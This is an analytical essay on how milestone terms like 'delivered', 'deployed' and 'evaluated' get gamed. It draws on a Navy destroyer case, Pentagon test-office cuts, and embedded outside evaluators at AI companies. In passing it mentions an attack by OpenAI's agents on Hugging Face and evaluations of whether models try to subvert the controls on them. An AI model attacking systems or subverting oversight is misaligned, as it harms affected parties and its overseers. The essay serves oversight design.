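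The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the "low" rating but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. On biological weapons, Mowshowitz agreed with the company's decision but still wanted to know what higher score would have changed it. Mowshowitz thinks most such decisions turn out well, which is some evidence that the people making them are competent, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whether to trust the next one.

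On November 30, three weeks after the release, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause doesn't contradict the "low" rating, which applies only to Mythos 5.2. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. Taken literally, the announcement covers only general release, so Anthropic can still use new models internally.

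## Whether stricter definitions and outside judges reduce gaming

Researchers who study gaming doubt that tightening vague definitions and having someone else apply them is enough to stop people from declaring a system finished too early, because managers in the job-training program found a way around each new rule. The case of a Navy destroyer tests this fairly directly, because Congress changed the definition of "delivered" after the Navy had already reported the ship delivered.

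### The destroyer that the Navy delivered twice

Bath Iron Works built the *Zumwalt*, the first of three large destroyers, and Raytheon was responsible for its combat system. In May 2016 the Navy took over the hull with its mechanical and electrical equipment and reported the ship delivered, although the combat system still had to be activated.

That December, Congress wrote its own definition of delivery, now section 8671 of title 10 of the US Code. According to the text on congress.wiki, a ship counts as delivered once the Secretary of the Navy "determines that the vessel is assembled and complete" and the Navy has taken custody of the vessel "and all systems contained in the vessel". The budget materials sent to Congress must include the delivery date. Until that date, nobody may list the ship as a "battle force ship" in the Naval Vessel Register or any other fleet inventory. That category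 covers warships that can contribute to combat and ships that directly support them.

The *Zumwalt*'s delivery date moved to May 2018, but the Navy didn't accept the ship until April 24, 2020, almost two years late. NAVSEA's *Navy Accepts Delivery of USS Zumwalt* (2020) calls this a "dual delivery approach" and describes the 2016 event as "Hull Mechanical & Electrical delivery", a much more informative name than "delivery".

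The stricter definition made the fleet count more accurate, because Congress no longer saw a destroyer without a working combat system listed among the ships ready to contribute. There is no sign that it got the ship finished sooner. It also introduced a small inaccuracy, because "undelivered" suggests a ship still in the yard, while NAVSEA reported that the *Zumwalt* had sailed over 9,000 miles and spent 100 days at sea in 2019. We can't tell from one ship how the law affects programs in general.

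### What "complete" still leaves open

The law lets the Secretary of the Navy decide what "complete" means. It doesn't list the equipment that must work or require a test, and the Secretary heads the service that wants the ship counted. For example, the Navy took delivery of the carrier *Ford* five months after Congress passed the new definition, although the program expected most of the ship's weapons elevators to be missing.

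The custody condition is harder to interpret loosely, because a transfer of custody leaves signed documents. But it covers only systems "contained in the vessel", so an elevator not yet installed arguably falls outside it. The law also applies only to ships funded from the Navy's main shipbuilding account, so a prototype built with research money could join the fleet without meeting the definition.

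Congress didn't define the later milestones either. In July 2026, more than six years after the second delivery, reporting of the *Zumwalt*'s initial operational capability (IOC) was on hold pending changes to the ship's test plan. Waiting until the testing is settled is closer to what auditors want than the Navy's earlier habit of declaring IOC first, so the delay isn't evidence of gaming. But Congress couldn't tell from a stricter definition of delivery when the ship would be ready to fight.

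### A test office with fewer people

Outside judges can correct self-interested declarations only if they have enough staff to check them. The Pentagon's test office has lost many of its staff. On May 27, 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its workforce and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO examined the results in June 2026.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 weapons programs in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff told GAO that they each had to cover more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know well. The office lost access to some test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and cuts to secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs. Staff said the cuts had raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented operational shortfalls.

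The Pentagon's reasons are plausible. Each military service has its own testers, so a second layer of review can repeat work and slow a program down. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and the office also gained a technical director and a group for space and strategic weapons. But a second review is not redundant if it can reach a different conclusion. The Navy's testers, for example, passed one variant of the Littoral Combat Ship that the Pentagon's office judged unsuitable.

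The cuts may matter most for the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast track, where the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts. Its staff worried that the services "could potentially" use the track to avoid some operational tests and some live-fire tests, which check how weapons perform and survive under real fire. GAO reported this as a risk but did not confirm any cases. The office would have trouble noticing one because it oversees so few of the efforts.

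### Assessors inside AI companies

AI developers now let outsiders see more than they used to. Outside testers used to get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which a tester can't learn by asking a model questions.

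In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from the nonprofit METR. Six METR staff got company equipment, desks and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could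 read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. "Employee-like access" is a vague milestone, and the disagreement over whether OpenAI has reached it is partly about what the phrase means.

The table compares three of the arrangements. Apollo Research's terms come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), NPR's report and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

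| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with employees it hasn't approved | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
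| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Redaction | Only in set categories, but Anthropic decides what falls in them | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; claims based on talks with employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models |

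Anthropic's categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication, so a warning could come out after the decision it concerns. Transluce's full findings will at least go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

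Funding is a smaller problem for outside judges than one might expect. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which may well make the models safer but gives the public less of a check on the company.

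The rule against publishing results on internal-only models revives the dispute over what counts as deployment. If Transluce found something alarming in an unreleased model, the public could learn of it only after OpenAI released the model, on a date of OpenAI's choosing.

### What METR could and couldn't publish

The most thorough outside assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews.

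METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The work started in August, so it may have been done under older terms. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a good reason, because publishing ways to accelerate AI research would add to the risk METR was assessing. METR listed important evidence that it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR about what it means.

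METR used its freedom to disagree. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

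That threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said the effect of AI on its research was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it also put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public version alone could not have made that criticism, which is the best evidence so far that inside access is worth having.

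The same case shows the limits of a precise threshold. METR's main estimate was that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR, an independent judge with unusual access, still couldn't tell whether the speedup was above or below 2.

METR also had no power to declare the threshold crossed, just as the Pentagon's test office could not stop the Navy from declaring the Triton drone operational. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but there is no public evidence that the review was the reason.

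The law sets the test office's duties, but the Secretary of Defense controls its staffing. METR, an AI assessor, doesn't depend on Anthropic for income, but it does depend on it for access, which a company can decline to renew. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

An earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed companies over a period. METR designed it to be repeated at intervals rather than tied to releases, so a company can't put off an assessment by calling its launch a preview. However, the participants approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

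### Eight parts of a definition

These cases suggest that a milestone definition should settle eight things: the object, the event, the evidence, the declarer, exclusions, a public record, an expiry date and a consequence. The last column applies these criteria to the law on ship delivery.

| Part | What the definition has to settle | Ship delivery under section 8671 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which version, with which equipment or safeguards | The ship and all systems in it |
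| Event | What has to happen | The Secretary finds the ship complete and the Navy gets custody |
| Exclusions | What doesn't count | Ships built with money from other accounts |
| Evidence | What somebody has to show | Not specified |
| Declarer | Who decides, and who may object | The Secretary; nobody has a formal right to object |
| Public record | Where outsiders can find the date and the reasons | The date goes into budget materials; the reasons need not |
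| Expiry | When the declaration lapses | Never |
| Consequence | What follows from declaring, or from failing to | The ship may count toward the battle force |

A missing expiry date matters far more for an AI model, which its developer may change every month, than for a ship, which the Navy accepts once. The drafts below are invented examples for a developer that hosts its own model and answers to a regulator.

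### Drafting "deployed"

A first draft of a definition might read, "A model is deployed when someone outside the company first uses it for anything except testing." This specifies which event counts as deployment and excludes testing, but it leaves most other details undefined.

If deployment means release to outside customers, a developer could use a model for its own research for months without counting it as deployed. It could then describe its first hundred customers as testers. After declaring a deployment date, it could replace the model with a more capable version and keep the old date.

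A repaired version needs two dates, and a reason to report them honestly:

> Each version of a model has an internal and an external start date. Internal use starts when any person or automated system in the company first relies on the version for work other than building or testing it. External use starts when anyone outside the company first gets access. Testers don't count if the developer has named them to the regulator beforehand and they have agreed not to use the model's output in their own work. The developer takes both dates from its access logs and files them within three days, and an auditor may check the logs. The regulator publishes the external date. A change to the model's weights, safeguards or tools requires a new entry. If an entry is missing or wrong, the developer's duties apply from the first day anyone had access.

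The draft mentions automated systems because an AI agent could start using a new model before any employee did. Under the rule about testers, a bank would not count as a tester while it used the model to fix its own software. In the earlier hypothetical launch, the developer could no longer gain 20 days by relabeling its partners as evaluators.

A developer could still hide one important change among hundreds of trivial ones, so each entry should describe the change and record whether the developer reran its main tests afterward.

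### Drafting "evaluated"

A reasonable first attempt at a definition is that a model has been evaluated when outside experts have tested it for dangerous capabilities and published their findings. Many current claims that a model has been evaluated are vaguer than this.

A milestone that requires outside experts to evaluate a model is still easy to game. The developer could give the experts an early version for three days, with the safeguards on. It could invite five teams and withdraw access from the four whose early results looked bad. It could remove most of the evidence from the experts' report before letting them publish their conclusion. In any of these cases, the developer could truthfully announce that outside experts had evaluated the model.

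> A model version counts as evaluated for a named risk when an outside evaluator has completed a plan it filed before testing. The plan lists the tests, the time and access they need, and the results that would delay release. The evaluator tests the version the developer will release, with safeguards on and off. Tests by the developer's own staff don't count. The evaluator decides when the work is complete, then publishes its conclusion, the kinds of evidence the developer withheld, and whether those gaps matter. A public register lists every plan, including abandoned ones. The evaluation lapses after six months or when the version changes, unless the evaluator repeats the most important tests. Without a current evaluation, the developer must label the model "not independently evaluated".

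The register would show when a developer had tried several evaluators to find a favorable one. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator will tend to prefer one that writes easy plans. The regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators from a list of qualified ones.

Even an assigned evaluator might, in good faith, choose a test that measures the wrong thing, and more careful wording can't fix that. The evaluation plan would also have to include evidence that its tests can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. For new risks, that evidence often won't exist, and the evaluator should say so in its conclusion.

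### Drafting "safe enough"

Suppose a company starts with the rule that "a model is safe enough for release when our safety committee judges its risks to be low." This at least makes clear who decides. But the committee can decide what "low" means after seeing the results, or call a risk low because a rival's model is worse. The company can also connect the model to customers' bank accounts after the committee has approved it as a chatbot.

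> A named official approves one version of the model, with listed safeguards, for listed uses, on a stated date. The official judges that the risk of each named harm is below a level the company published before testing, and gives the reasons in a safety case. The official also lists the harms that the approval doesn't cover. An outside reviewer who has read the full case publishes a verdict before release. If the reviewer disagrees, the board must vote on the release and publish its reasons. The approval ends after six months, or sooner if someone defeats a safeguard that the case relies on. The company must then renew it with new evidence or withdraw the model.

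METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February report in May, too late to affect any decision made in the meantime.

This version gives companies a new incentive not to look for ways around their own safeguards, because a company that finds one loses its approval. To counter this, the regulator could give a company a short period to fix a flaw that it reports itself, but no such period if an outsider finds the flaw first. The regulator could also pay outsiders to search for flaws.

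The company could also set a very lenient risk level. The definition can't prevent this, but it would make the choice public before anyone knew the results, so critics could object in time. The final sentence is useless once the developer has published the model's weights. Approving that kind of release would require a safety case that holds even after users remove the safeguards.

### Who would do all this checking?

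Each of these repairs turns a one-sentence definition into a paragraph, and lawyers can dispute each exclusion. The Navy called it impractical to fully define a complete ship, and a regulator might reasonably conclude the same about AI models, which change far faster than ships. A developer of a simple writing aid shouldn't need these longer definitions. They are easier to justify when declaring a milestone met too early could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse.

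They would also need many more qualified judges. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. If five developers each had four major releases a year, and each release needed an assessment of that size for each of four risks, the 80 assessments would take about 2,200 person-weeks, or roughly 48 people working full time. The cost would be small for companies of this size, but many of the people with the right skills already work for the developers. With too few judges, a developer could satisfy the stricter wording with a rushed review by someone who didn't know the field, which is close to what the Pentagon's remaining test staff say they now have to provide.
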